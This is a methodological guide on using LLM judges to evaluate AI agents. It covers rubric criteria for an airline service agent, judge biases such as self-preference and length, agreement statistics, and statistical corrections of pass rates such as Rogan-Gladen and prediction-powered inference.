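A judge prompted only to decide whether the agent gave good customer service has to supply its own definition of "good", which may change from run to run. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark graded with rubrics, requires each criterion to be clear, measurable, independent of the others and limited to one thing. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) adds that no two criteria should penalise the same error, and that each should contain everything the judge needs to apply it. In that study, the judges and human experts disagreed systematically on criteria that left cultural knowledge implicit.

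For the airline agent, four criteria could replace "good customer service":

| Name | Criterion | What the judge must read |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | The agent carried out each request, refused it with a reason, or passed it to a person | The conversation |
| Disclosed | Before taking payment, the agent said whether the fare is refundable | The conversation, with tool calls in their place |
| Agreed | The customer agreed to each change before the agent made it | The same |
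| True | Every claim about the booking and every promise has support | The conversation, tool results, final state and policy |

An agent that wrongly calls a fare refundable passes "Disclosed" and fails "True", so the error counts only once. The criteria deliberately exclude tone. If the airline cares about tone, that needs a separate criterion, such as whether the agent acknowledged a complaint before asking for a booking number.

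Each of these still needs exact wording. Here are two versions of "Disclosed":

- **Vague:** "The agent explained the fare conditions properly."
- **Precise:** "Before the tool call that takes payment, the agent told the customer whether the fare is refundable. Fail if the agent did not say, said so only after payment, or only referred to the fare rules. Not applicable if the agent took no payment."

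An agent that writes "standard fare rules apply" could pass or fail under the first version, but it fails under the second. Somebody who knows the policy and has read some transcripts should supply the boundary cases, since two careful readers would otherwise disagree about them.

Stating the requirements works better than listing every possible error. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found that stating the requirements removed 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer in a question-answering test. In a separate instruction-following test, a list of 25 error types helped the judge find 7.7 points more of the real errors but raised its false-alarm rate by 19 points.

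A good rubric can matter more than an expensive judge. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), small judges gave exam answers the same scores as the most expensive ones, and the choice of judge explained 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. But these exams had official answers, which accounted for nearly all of the rubric's effect. When twelve judges scored essays in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), differences in the judges' severity explained 16.7% of the variation. Judging customer service is probably more like scoring essays.

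### The form of the verdict

**Pass/fail or a scale.** LLM judges score less precisely than a long numeric scale implies. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites an earlier test, ELITR-Bench, in which a judge's ten-point scores corresponded to only three levels of human score. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared numeric scales and found that judges agreed with people most on 0–5 and least on 0–10.

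There is less evidence that pass/fail verdicts are more accurate than a short scale. In *Autorubric* (2026), a judge matched people's labels on 87% of factual-accuracy verdicts. On criteria with ordered levels, it matched the exact level only 38–58% of the time, though it was within one level 85–93% of the time. These results are hard to compare because guessing is right more often with two options than with five, and the criteria measured different things. *SLR-Eval* (2026) offers a closer comparison and found little difference. Repeated LLM judgements agreed 94.1% of the time on two-way verdicts and 92.3% on three-way ones.

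The better argument for pass/fail is that an engineer can see what to fix from a failed "Disclosed" check but not from a 3 out of 5 for communication. If a quality has degrees, the evidence supports using at most about three levels, each with a written description.

A judge can score **one criterion per call or all at once**. Anthropic suggests a separate judge for each criterion. The usual worry about scoring them together is the *halo effect*, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on the others. *LLM Judges as Raters* found this effect in its judges, but in the two essay sets where people and judges scored the same traits, no judge showed more of it than the more affected human rater.

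It is less clear whether separate calls fix the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three LLM judges with and without separate calls on 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion, and its main conclusions held in both cases. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that separate calls slightly increased judges' favouritism towards their own output.

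Separate calls are still a sensible default, mainly because a team can reword and regrade one criterion without affecting the other three. The example suite would then need 800 calls per evaluation instead of 200. Rao and Callison-Burch found that cost rose far less than the number of calls, but the difference will be smaller when every call repeats a long transcript. *MyPCBench* (2026) sends the whole run again for each criterion but keeps the cost down by using a small, cheap model.

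**Single runs or pairs.** A judge can also compare two runs and choose the better one. This works for questions such as which of two versions writes clearer replies, but it can't give a pass rate, because the better run may still be unacceptable. It also takes more judge calls. Comparing every run of an old version with every run of a new one on the same task takes 25 comparisons, or 1,000 across the suite, and 2,000 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Grading the runs singly takes 400 calls, each covering the whole rubric.

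**An "unknown" option.** Anthropic recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information, so that it doesn't invent a reason for a verdict. "Not applicable" should be a separate answer for runs where the criterion doesn't apply, such as a payment disclosure criterion in a run with no payment. A run with a missing tool result should get "Unknown", because it may contain a failure that the judge can't see. Both answers exclude the run from that criterion's pass rate, as abstentions were excluded from Rao and Callison-Burch's accuracy figures, so a judge that abstains on difficult runs will make the agent look better. The team should report the number of "Unknown" verdicts and have a person review and decide those runs.

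Reasons can affect the verdict only if the judge writes them first. *Counsel* (2026) and *AJ-Bench* (2026) both ask for the analysis first and the verdict last, but this order doesn't reliably improve accuracy. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open models as judges of pairs of answers. The models agreed with people 71.2% of the time when they wrote reasons first and 72.3% when they gave only a verdict, a difference within the margin of error.

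Reasoning seems to help more when the judge has a long record to work through. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked judges to mark the steps at which computer-use agents completed each part of a task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.8 out of 100 with no reasoning and 94.3 with maximum reasoning. But its score on whether a part was feasible fell from 67.5 to 61.9, because with more reasoning it judged more infeasible parts to be feasible.

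A judge's reason is most useful when it points to evidence. Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source text and required the judge to cite them in every complaint. False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of real errors the judge found fell by only 0.5 points. An airline judge can likewise cite message and tool-call numbers, so a person can check its verdict in seconds.

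### What the judge reads

A judge that sees only the request and the final reply can flag many faulty runs without being able to tell them from correct ones. Four of Mohammadi's six fault types left the reply identical to the one in the correct run. A mid-sized Qwen model that read only the request and reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs at exactly the same rate.

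The same model caught all 200 of these faults when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one, and it flagged none of the 100 correct runs. It still did badly on invented promises. It flagged one of the four promises every time, but the other three only once in 42 cases. An instruction to check the steps evidently doesn't make a judge check the sentences of the reply, so "True" needs to be a separate criterion. A smaller Llama model flagged every correct run as faulty, so seeing the full record doesn't make a weak judge reliable. The faults were planted in scripted runs, and an agent's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

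Paying for a stronger judge doesn't make up for missing evidence. Kumar and colleagues gave three judges 1,100 claims to check, with and without the document each claim came from. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of good items and the share of bad items a judge gets right, which is 0.5 by chance. It was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

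The judge also needs the right evidence. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the correct source with one from another question, false alarms rose to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source at all. Adding up to ten irrelevant documents to the correct one did much less harm, lowering the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. An airline judge can therefore be given the whole policy if the alternative is an automatic search that might fetch the wrong page.

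For the example suite, the judge should get the full conversation with tool calls and raw results in order, the policy the agent had on that date, and a list of database changes. The prompt should instruct the judge to check the agent's statements and not treat them as evidence. It should leave out the gold standard's pass or fail, since a judge given the result may simply repeat it, and the team would lose its second opinion.

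### Long transcripts

An airline run with fifteen tool calls fits easily into one prompt. Computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by looking at screenshots and clicking, leave much longer records. Most of the evidence on how length affects judging comes from these agents.

The final screenshot is often not enough to judge a run. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 931 runs by phone agents. A simple judge that saw only the final screenshot was right 80.5–85.5% of the time, depending on the model behind it. Giving it 48 screenshots sampled across the run raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points. With 192 screenshots, shrunk to keep the total number of pixels the same, accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower than with 48. The simple judge also matched or beat most of the elaborate published judges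 while using a fraction of the tokens.

Adding material to the judge's prompt can hurt its verdicts even when nothing has been shrunk or removed. When *SeekJudge* (2026) kept the decisive screenshot in the prompt and added others from the same run, the verdicts got worse. The paper instead condenses each step into a few lines of text and lets the judge go back to individual screenshots with a specific question.

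Searching the record like this helps some judges and harms others. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record themselves doing pairs of closely related tasks, then swapped the instructions within each pair. Every swapped recording therefore shows competent work on the wrong request. One 115-step recording of a logo design includes a pentagon where the instruction asked for a triangle, and the later steps all go as planned. The table compares judges that received the whole record at once with judges that searched it with tools, on the harder part of the test.

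| Judge | Good runs accepted | Bad runs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole record | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, whole record | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, with tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |

Even the best of these wrongly rejected more than a quarter of the good runs. Lù and colleagues chose the hard items because other judges had got them wrong, so ordinary runs should be easier to judge. GPT-5.5 with tools reached 92.6% on the other items.

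Judging step by step gives more detail than one verdict on the whole run. *OSWorld-Pro* had people label every step of 305 runs with the part of the task the agent was working on, whether that part was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The researchers first asked the judge about each step and each part separately, which could take thousands of calls for one run. They then had it judge the steps in order, and finally put the whole run into a single call, because the judge kept needing information from earlier steps. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted that many screenshots in one call.

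In that final design, GPT-5.6 Sol was correct 94.1% of the time on whether the agent had completed a part of the task, close to an independent human reviewer's 95.6%. It was much weaker on feasibility (61.9% against 91.6%) and on whether a step made progress (74.7% against 94.1%). A team can reasonably use a judge to determine which parts of a task the agent finished, but should be wary of its verdicts on whether a failed part was possible.

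When a transcript doesn't fit in the judge's context window, many pipelines cut it. A good run fails "Disclosed" if the cut removes the message about refunds, and a bad run may pass "True" if the cut removes the tool result that contradicts a promise. The harness should mark every gap, and the rubric should require "unknown" wherever the missing text could change the verdict. Trimming bulky tool results is usually better than dropping messages. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the 11% of a source closest to the claims kept 98% of its ability to find errors, although false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer.

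### Giving the judge a reference answer

Giving a judge a stored correct answer works only if the judge grades against it, and many judges don't when the answer contradicts what they learned in training.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this with thirteen judges and four sets of factual questions. They replaced each correct reference with a wrong one and told the judge to grade against the reference it had been given. An answer that matched the wrong reference should then pass. The drop was largest when the replacement was another answer of the same type picked at random from the same set:

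| Judge | Accuracy on science questions, original reference | Random wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets. Among the other models, larger size alone didn't reduce the loss. The loss almost disappeared when the replacement reference matched the answer the judge would have given, so the judges could follow the procedure but overrode references they disagreed with. Firmer instructions cut GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason first increased the loss to 66.2.

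An airline's policy can create the same conflict even when nobody has planted an error. If the airline allows free cancellation for 48 hours and the judge has mostly read about 24 hours, an older judge may fail an agent that gave the right answer. A simple test is to change one figure in the policy and check that the verdicts change to match. But a judge that always follows the reference would also enforce the mistaken $150 certificate in τ-bench, so it makes sense to check in a separate call whether the reference fits the policy.

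A correct reference can also mislead a judge if it is only one of many acceptable answers. Kumar and colleagues (October 2026) asked a judge to find errors in news summaries. Given only the article, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.769. Adding a correct human-written summary cut that to 0.618 and raised the share of correct sentences it flagged as errors from 31% to 70%. True sentences probably looked unsupported when the reference summary left them out.

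On questions with one correct answer, by contrast, the judge scored higher when given the reference answer (0.919) instead of the background text (0.852). Part of that gain is automatic, because a correct reply repeats the reference. Each finding comes from one judge and one dataset, but repeat runs gave nearly the same figures. The airline's judge should be given the exact refund due, but not an example of a good reply to the customer.

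The prompt should also say what the reference is for. Shi and colleagues gave their eleven judges reference answers written by GPT-4o. Agreement with people was 74.0% and 74.8% for two existing prompts that included the reference with little guidance, and 79.1% for a prompt that told the judge to check facts against the reference and compare how closely each answer matched it. This last prompt also discouraged any content beyond the reference, which may help when choosing the better of two answers, but for news summaries it would encourage the error that Kumar and colleagues found. A safer instruction for the airline judge is: "Use the reference for the refund amount only. Do not penalise other wording or additional true information."

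### Known biases and what to do about them

Some biases come from the prompt, and a new judge model won't fix them. Others come from the judge model and remain under a new prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, puts position bias in the first group and self-preference in the second.

A judge comparing two answers may favour one because of its position in the prompt. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring each response in its own prompt, which is another reason to grade runs singly. If a team needs pairwise comparisons, the judge should see each pair in both orders. Pombal and colleagues count a pair as a tie if the two orders produce different winners. The order of the permitted verdicts can also matter, so Rao and Callison-Burch shuffle them and log the random seed.

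**Length.** Judges tend to reward long answers and often fail to notice when an answer is too long. The judge in *Autorubric* identified 70% of overly brief answers but only 14% of verbose ones. For agents, *BabelJudge* (2026) describes a related bias towards runs with more steps, whether or not the steps add anything. Criteria that name the required content reduce the effect of padding, and *Grading Needs a Rubric* found no length bias once its judges had a rubric and an official answer. If the airline wants short replies, code can count the words.

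Pombal and colleagues measured self-preference, a judge's bias toward its own outputs, using criteria that code could verify. For each of twelve judges, they compared how often it wrongly passed its own failures with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures, but this ratio is based on a small number of errors, since 97% of its verdicts there were correct. On simple formatting instructions, only two of the twelve judges showed a statistically clear bias.

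Self-preference can still change a total score enough to matter. On HealthBench, a medical test with more subjective criteria, it shifted scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges. Criteria about communication and criteria that subtract points for bad behaviour were among the most affected. It is therefore safer to write "the agent made only promises that the policy supports" than "the agent made an unsupported promise". The bias was also much stronger in pairwise comparisons.

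The first countermeasure is to use a judge from a different model family than the agent. This matters most when a team is choosing between models from different companies. If both versions of the agent run on the same model, much of the bias should cancel out. *OSWorld-Pro* presents it as somewhat reassuring that its GPT-5.6 Sol judge ranked four Claude models above itself, but this is weak evidence against bias, since human graders might have ranked GPT-5.6 Sol even lower.

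The other common remedy is a panel of judges from several model families. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five reduced self-preference without removing it, and that accurate judges helped more than varied ones. Asking one model several times is no substitute for a panel. Mohammadi took the majority of three verdicts from the same judge and got no measurable improvement from the extra calls.

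Even judges from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took the most confident errors of Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text, and checked the verdicts of LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on the same items. The LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. Agreement within a panel of judges is therefore poor evidence that its verdict is right, and measuring how often the panel is wrong requires comparing its verdicts with people's.

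## Checking the judge against people and correcting for its errors

When people grade some of the same runs as the judge, their labels show which mistakes the judge makes. The team can also use these labels to correct the pass rate it reports.

In the worked figures below, both the judge and people pass a run of the example suite only if it meets every criterion that applies. In practice, a team should also keep the labels for each criterion, because a judge may be reliable on "Disclosed" but unreliable on "True".

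### Building the human-labelled set

The labellers should know the airline's policy and be able to read a tool call. For *MM-ToolSandBox*, three experts in tool-using agents each labelled the same 100 runs, 20 from each of five agent configurations. They did not see the judge's verdicts, but they had everything the judge had, including its prompt, the completion criteria and the changes to the database. If labellers see more than the judge, a disagreement may only mean that the judge lacked a document. In *SLR-Eval*, where agents look for flaws in software design proposals, the two human reviewers also knew the agents only by letter, so they could not be influenced by a model's reputation.

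Experts also disagree with one another. Any two of the three experts gave the same verdict on about 89% of runs, and the two *SLR-Eval* reviewers matched on 89.6% of 852 verdicts. *MM-ToolSandBox* settled disputes by majority vote. A team with two labellers can ask a third person who knows the policy to decide, as long as it sets that rule before labelling starts. It should also keep the original labels, because frequent disputes over one criterion usually mean it needs rewording.

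Dropping the cases where human reviewers disagree makes the judge look better than it is. The *SLR-Eval* panel of judges matched one reviewer on 92.4% of all criteria and the other on 89.7%, but it matched both on 95.8% of the criteria where the reviewers agreed.

The team should draw the runs to label at random from those it wants to score. Choosing runs because they look interesting, or because the judge failed them, can badly distort a corrected pass rate, as a worked case below shows.

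The team will use some labelled runs to improve the judge. It reads the cases where the judge disagrees with the labels, rewords a criterion, adds an example to the prompt and tries again. After a few rounds, the judge does well on those runs, partly because the prompt has been tailored to them. Luck also inflates the score of the prompt the team picks. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on 50 labelled runs, and each prompt is right 80% of the time in the long run. The standard error of each score is 5.7 points, so if the prompts' errors were unrelated, the best score would be almost nine points too high on average. Versions of one prompt share many errors, which makes the exaggeration smaller, but the picked prompt's score still tends to be too high.

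The team therefore needs a second labelled set, the test set, that nobody looks at until the prompt is final. All five runs of a task should go into the same set, because tuning the prompt on four of them in effect tunes it on the fifth. If the team changes the prompt again because of the test results, it has used the test set for tuning and needs a newly labelled set for the next test.

### Agreement, kappa and the two error rates

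Suppose people labelled 100 earlier runs of the airline agent, with these results:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| People fail | 20 | 20 | 40 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of runs on which the judge and the people match, here 77%. The *false-pass rate* is the share of bad runs that the judge passes, here 20 of 40, or 50%. The *false-fail rate* is the share of good runs that the judge fails, here 3 of 60, or 5%. This judge is lenient, but a reader couldn't tell that from raw agreement alone.

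*Cohen's kappa* adjusts raw agreement for the matches that two graders would get by chance:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the raw agreement and E is the agreement expected if each grader kept its own pass rate but gave verdicts at random. The judge passes 77% of the runs and people pass 60%, so E = 0.60 × 0.77 + 0.40 × 0.23 = 0.554, and κ = (0.77 − 0.554) / 0.446 = 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

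A second judge in *MM-ToolSandBox*, which checks whether the simulated user behaved sensibly, had the same raw agreement. It matched a human labeller on 77 of 100 runs, but its kappa was only 0.142. The labeller passed 90 of the 100, so a judge that passed every run without reading it would have agreed on 90%. The actual judge passed six of the ten runs the labeller failed, a false-pass rate of 60%. *MM-ToolSandBox* attributes the low kappa to the rarity of user failures, and kappa does fall when one verdict is rare, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. The false-pass rate doesn't depend on rarity in that way, and 60% is poor, although with only ten runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

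For the judge that scored the agents, *MM-ToolSandBox* compared four models with the experts' majority verdict, which passed 44 of the 100 runs:

| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 0.71 | 3.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 0.74 | 17.9% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.68 | 16.1% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.58 | 3.6% | 40.9% |

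The first two are almost equal in agreement and kappa but err in opposite directions. *MM-ToolSandBox* chose Sonnet because it rarely passes a failed run, which suits a check before release. A team that reads every failed run to look for causes might prefer Qwen, since Sonnet marks more than a quarter of the good runs as failures.

### Consistency and accuracy

A judge is consistent if it gives the same run the same verdict twice, and accurate if the verdict is right. Teams often measure consistency because it needs no human labels. When *MM-ToolSandBox* reran its Sonnet judge on fixed runs, the scores had a standard deviation below 1.3 points, but the same judge failed 12 of the 44 good runs. On τ²-bench, a judge also repeated its verdicts but disagreed with the gold standard.

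Taking the majority of several verdicts makes the judge's usual answer more likely, so it reduces occasional random errors but reinforces errors the judge makes most of the time. If a judge misreads a certain run 20% of the time, the majority of three independent verdicts is wrong 10% of the time and the majority of five is wrong 6% of the time. But if it misses a certain false promise 70% of the time, the majority of three verdicts misses it 78% of the time and the majority of five misses it 84% of the time.

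*SLR-Eval* used nine verdicts per criterion, three from each of three models by different companies. The two reviewers labelled 28 agent responses from 14 tasks, which gave the 852 verdicts mentioned above. A single LLM verdict matched the first reviewer 91.3% of the time and the second 88.5%. The majority of nine matched them 92.4% and 89.7% of the time, which is about one point better but takes nine times as many LLM verdicts.

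In most of its remaining errors, the panel withheld credit. It did so in 55 of its 65 disagreements with the first reviewer, in 86 of 88 with the second, and in all 32 of its errors on criteria where the reviewers agreed with each other. The published percentages imply that both reviewers gave credit for about 211 criteria, so the panel rejected roughly 15% of the criteria that both passed and accepted none that both failed. The 95.8% agreement alone does not show this imbalance.

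Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found closer agreement in *SkillForgeBench*, a test of whether agents follow written procedures. They ran one judge, GPT-5.5, twice on an agent's work on 50 tasks and compared both runs with human judgements on 941 decisions. The two runs differed from each other on 3.3% of decisions and from the human on 3.6% and 3.4%, with a kappa of about 0.90. If the errors had been independent, the two runs would have differed from each other about twice as often as either differed from the human. The counts imply that about half of the errors in one run recurred in the other, and voting across repeated runs of this judge would not remove those.

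Li and colleagues then had a judge from another company, Sonnet 5.5, grade the same work. One of their scores counts a task as complete only if the agent meets every criterion for the finished work. On this score, the leading agent got 52% with GPT-5.5 as the judge (56% in the second run), 54% with human judgements and 30% with Sonnet 5.5. Small differences in strictness on each criterion add up when one failed criterion fails the whole task, as in the example suite. Both judges ranked the three agents in the same order, and the agents in *MM-ToolSandBox* also kept nearly the same order under judges from other companies. An uncorrected judge is evidently more reliable for comparing agents than for deciding whether any of them meets a fixed standard.

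### Correcting the pass rate

If a team knows the judge's error rates, it can work back from the judge's pass rate to the true one. Let θ be the true share of good runs, q₁ the share of good runs that the judge passes, and q₀ the share of bad runs that it fails. (Statisticians call q₁ sensitivity and q₀ specificity.) The judge's pass rate p is made up of good runs it rightly passes and bad runs it wrongly passes:

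p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (1 − q₀) + (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ, and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges and gives a confidence interval.

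In the example suite, the judge passes 160 of 200 runs, so p = 0.80. On the labelled set, it passed 57 of 60 good runs (q₁ = 0.95) and failed 20 of 40 bad ones (q₀ = 0.50). The corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.30/0.45, or 66.7%. At that rate, 200 runs would include about 133 good ones and 67 bad ones. The judge would pass about 127 of the good runs and 33 of the bad ones, which matches the 160 it actually passed. The gold standard's 67.5% is close to the corrected rate only by coincidence.

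The formula also shows that an uncorrected judge distorts comparisons. When θ rises by 20 points, p rises by only 0.45 × 20 = 9 points. The lenient judge therefore understates the improvement by more than half, even if it grades both versions by the same standard.

The corrected rate is uncertain because the judge scored a limited number of runs and because people labelled a limited number of good and bad ones. With n judged runs, m₁ labelled good runs and m₀ labelled bad runs, the variance is approximately

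[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

For the example suite, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.00080, 0.00069 and 0.00035. Dividing their sum by 0.45² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 9.5 points, so the 95% interval extends about 19 points either side of 66.7%. The naive interval, 80% give or take 5.5 points, is much narrower but doesn't contain the corrected estimate. These calculations treat runs as independent, and grouping runs by task would usually widen the intervals. In simulations by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, the naive interval almost never contained the true rate except at a few values of θ, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

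In *MM-ToolSandBox*, the Sonnet judge marked the best agent as successful on 48.8% of 258 tasks. Applying the same correction with that judge's measured error rates (q₁ = 0.727, q₀ = 0.964) gives about 65%, give or take 15 points. The benchmark's headline result, that even the best model stays below 50%, may therefore be largely due to a strict judge. This estimate is rough because the error rates come from runs by five agent configurations and may differ for the best one.

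### When hand labels alone do better

If people labelled 100 fresh runs of the airline agent and the team ignored the judge, the interval would be about 9 points either side, half as wide as the one from the formula. Even if the judge scored an unlimited number of runs, the formula's interval would still be about 14 points either side, because the judge's error rates would be estimated from the same 100 labels.

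Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when using the judge helps. They consider a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad runs, and assume that judged runs cost nothing. For an agent with a true pass rate of 50%, the judge must be right more than about 85% of the time before the formula can do better than the same number of hand labels alone. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the formula does better when the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tried reached the required quality on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two chatbots' replies. GPT-4.1-mini did reach it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

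They also suggest labelling about ten runs of each kind first, then dividing the remaining labels according to where the judge errs most. In the example suite this would barely help, since the best split of 100 labels would narrow the interval only from 18.7 points to 18.3. The interval is wide mainly because the formula divides by 0.45, which more than doubles any error in the numerator. When q₀ + q₁ is close to 1, the judge's verdict carries almost no information and the formula becomes unreliable because the divisor is close to zero.

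A judge can still be worth having when hand labels alone would be a cheaper way to estimate a single pass rate. It gives a verdict on every run, which helps people find failures to read, and a team may be able to reuse the hand labels in later evaluations if the judge's error rates stay the same.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the human labels to measure the judge's average error directly, without estimating q₀ and q₁. It takes four steps:

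1. The judge scores every run, and the team records its pass rate.
2. People label a random sample of runs of the same kind, which the judge also scores.
3. The team subtracts the people's pass rate on the sample from the judge's. The difference estimates how far the judge overstates.
4. The team subtracts that difference from the judge's overall pass rate.

On the 100 labelled runs, the judge passed 77% and people passed 60%, so the judge overstated the pass rate by 17 points. Subtracting 17 points from the judge's 80% pass rate gives a corrected rate of 63%, if the labelled runs are a fair sample of the same kind of run.

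The earlier formula gave 66.7% from the same data. Both methods in effect start from the people's 60% and adjust it because the judge passed 80% of the new runs but only 77% of the labelled ones. Plain prediction-powered inference adds this 3-point difference unchanged. The formula divides it by 0.45 and adds 6.7 points, because a lenient judge's pass rate moves by less than half of any real change. This larger adjustment is right if the share of good runs has really risen, but it magnifies noise if the 3-point difference is due to chance.

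A tuned version, PPI++, instead multiplies the difference by a factor that minimizes the variance. Here the factor is about 0.41, which gives an estimate of 61.2%. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, explains that a factor near zero makes the estimate rely on the human labels alone, so a bad judge has little effect on it.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods and proves that, in large random samples, plain prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the formula unless the judge is perfect. For pass/fail verdicts, no standard method does better than the tuned version. The paper's variance formulas give the following half-widths for the example suite, assuming a true rate of 66.7%, 200 judged runs and 100 fresh runs that both people and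 the judge score. The last column is for a judge that is right on 95% of both good and bad runs, instead of the lenient judge.

| Method | Lenient judge | Better judge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hand labels alone | 9.2 points | 9.2 points |
| Error-rate formula | 19 points | 8.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | 10.0 points | 7.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |

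With the lenient judge, even the tuned method helps only as much as 23 more hand labels would, compared with about 110 for the better judge.

Results on real data are similar. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rival models, with human labels for about 41 to 49 comparisons per pair. The two LLM judges were weak, with q₀ + q₁ between 1.14 and 1.46. The full width of the 90% intervals was 27 to 30 points for the tuned method, 35 to 44 for the plain one and 76 to 96 for the formula. An ordinary interval from the human labels alone would have been about 24 to 26 points wide, so judges this weak added no precision.

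Divekar measured the quality of search results with 30 human-labelled queries and 60,000 more that Claude 3 Sonnet judged at a cost of $946. Adding the judged queries cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as 18 more human-labelled queries would have. Judging only 3,000 queries gave nearly the same result, so most of that money was unnecessary. In a live search system, 100 human labels and 8,400 LLM judgements gave a ranking of three versions that a later test on customers confirmed.

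### When each correction fails

Both methods depend on the labelled runs resembling the scored ones, though in different ways. The table shows both methods applied to three cases based on the example suite. In the first two rows, the team reuses its 100 old labels.

| What happened | True rate | Judge alone | Formula | Prediction-powered, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent improved, and the judge's error rates stayed the same | 80% | 86% | 80% | 69% |
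| The agent made new kinds of mistake, and the judge now passes 80% of bad runs | 66.7% | 90% | 89% | 73% |
| People labelled all 40 runs the judge failed but only 40 of the 160 it passed | 66.7% | 80% | 96% | 78% |

In the first row, the formula stays correct because it requires only that the judge's two error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge still overstates by 17 points, but the judge now overstates by only 6 because there are fewer bad runs for it to pass by mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show this advantage of the formula in simulations. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirms it, even though its own method competes with the formula. When the share of good runs in the labelled set was 30% or 70% instead of matching the test, that method was off by 14 points, while the formula's average error stayed below 0.7 points.

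The problem in the second row is harder to guard against. The old agent's bad runs may mostly have omitted disclosures, which the judge catches, while the new agent's bad runs contain false promises, which the judge often misses. The formula then gives a rise of 22 points even though nothing has improved. A change in the task mix can cause the same error even if the agent stays the same, for example if the suite gains many requests about baggage and the judge applies the baggage policy badly.

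In practice, a judge's error rates differ between agents. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) measured each judge's error rates on one agent and used them to correct its verdicts on another. The average error in the estimated difference between two agents rose from 4.3 points without the correction to 6.7 points with it, and the correction increased the error in 58% of 180 comparisons. The size of the increase is uncertain, and one of its two confidence intervals just includes zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly concludes from theory that using one set of error rates for different models can bias a comparison between them. It adds that corrected estimates can degrade sharply as the judge gets worse.

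In the third row, the team used the judge's verdicts to choose which runs to label. The sample therefore contains too many runs that the judge failed, which makes the judge look better at catching bad runs than it is (80% instead of 50%) and worse at passing good ones. The team can correct this if it knows how it sampled. Each labelled run that the judge passed represents four such runs in the suite, so counting it four times brings both methods back to 66.7%. A team that picked runs by intuition can't make this correction because it doesn't have the weights.

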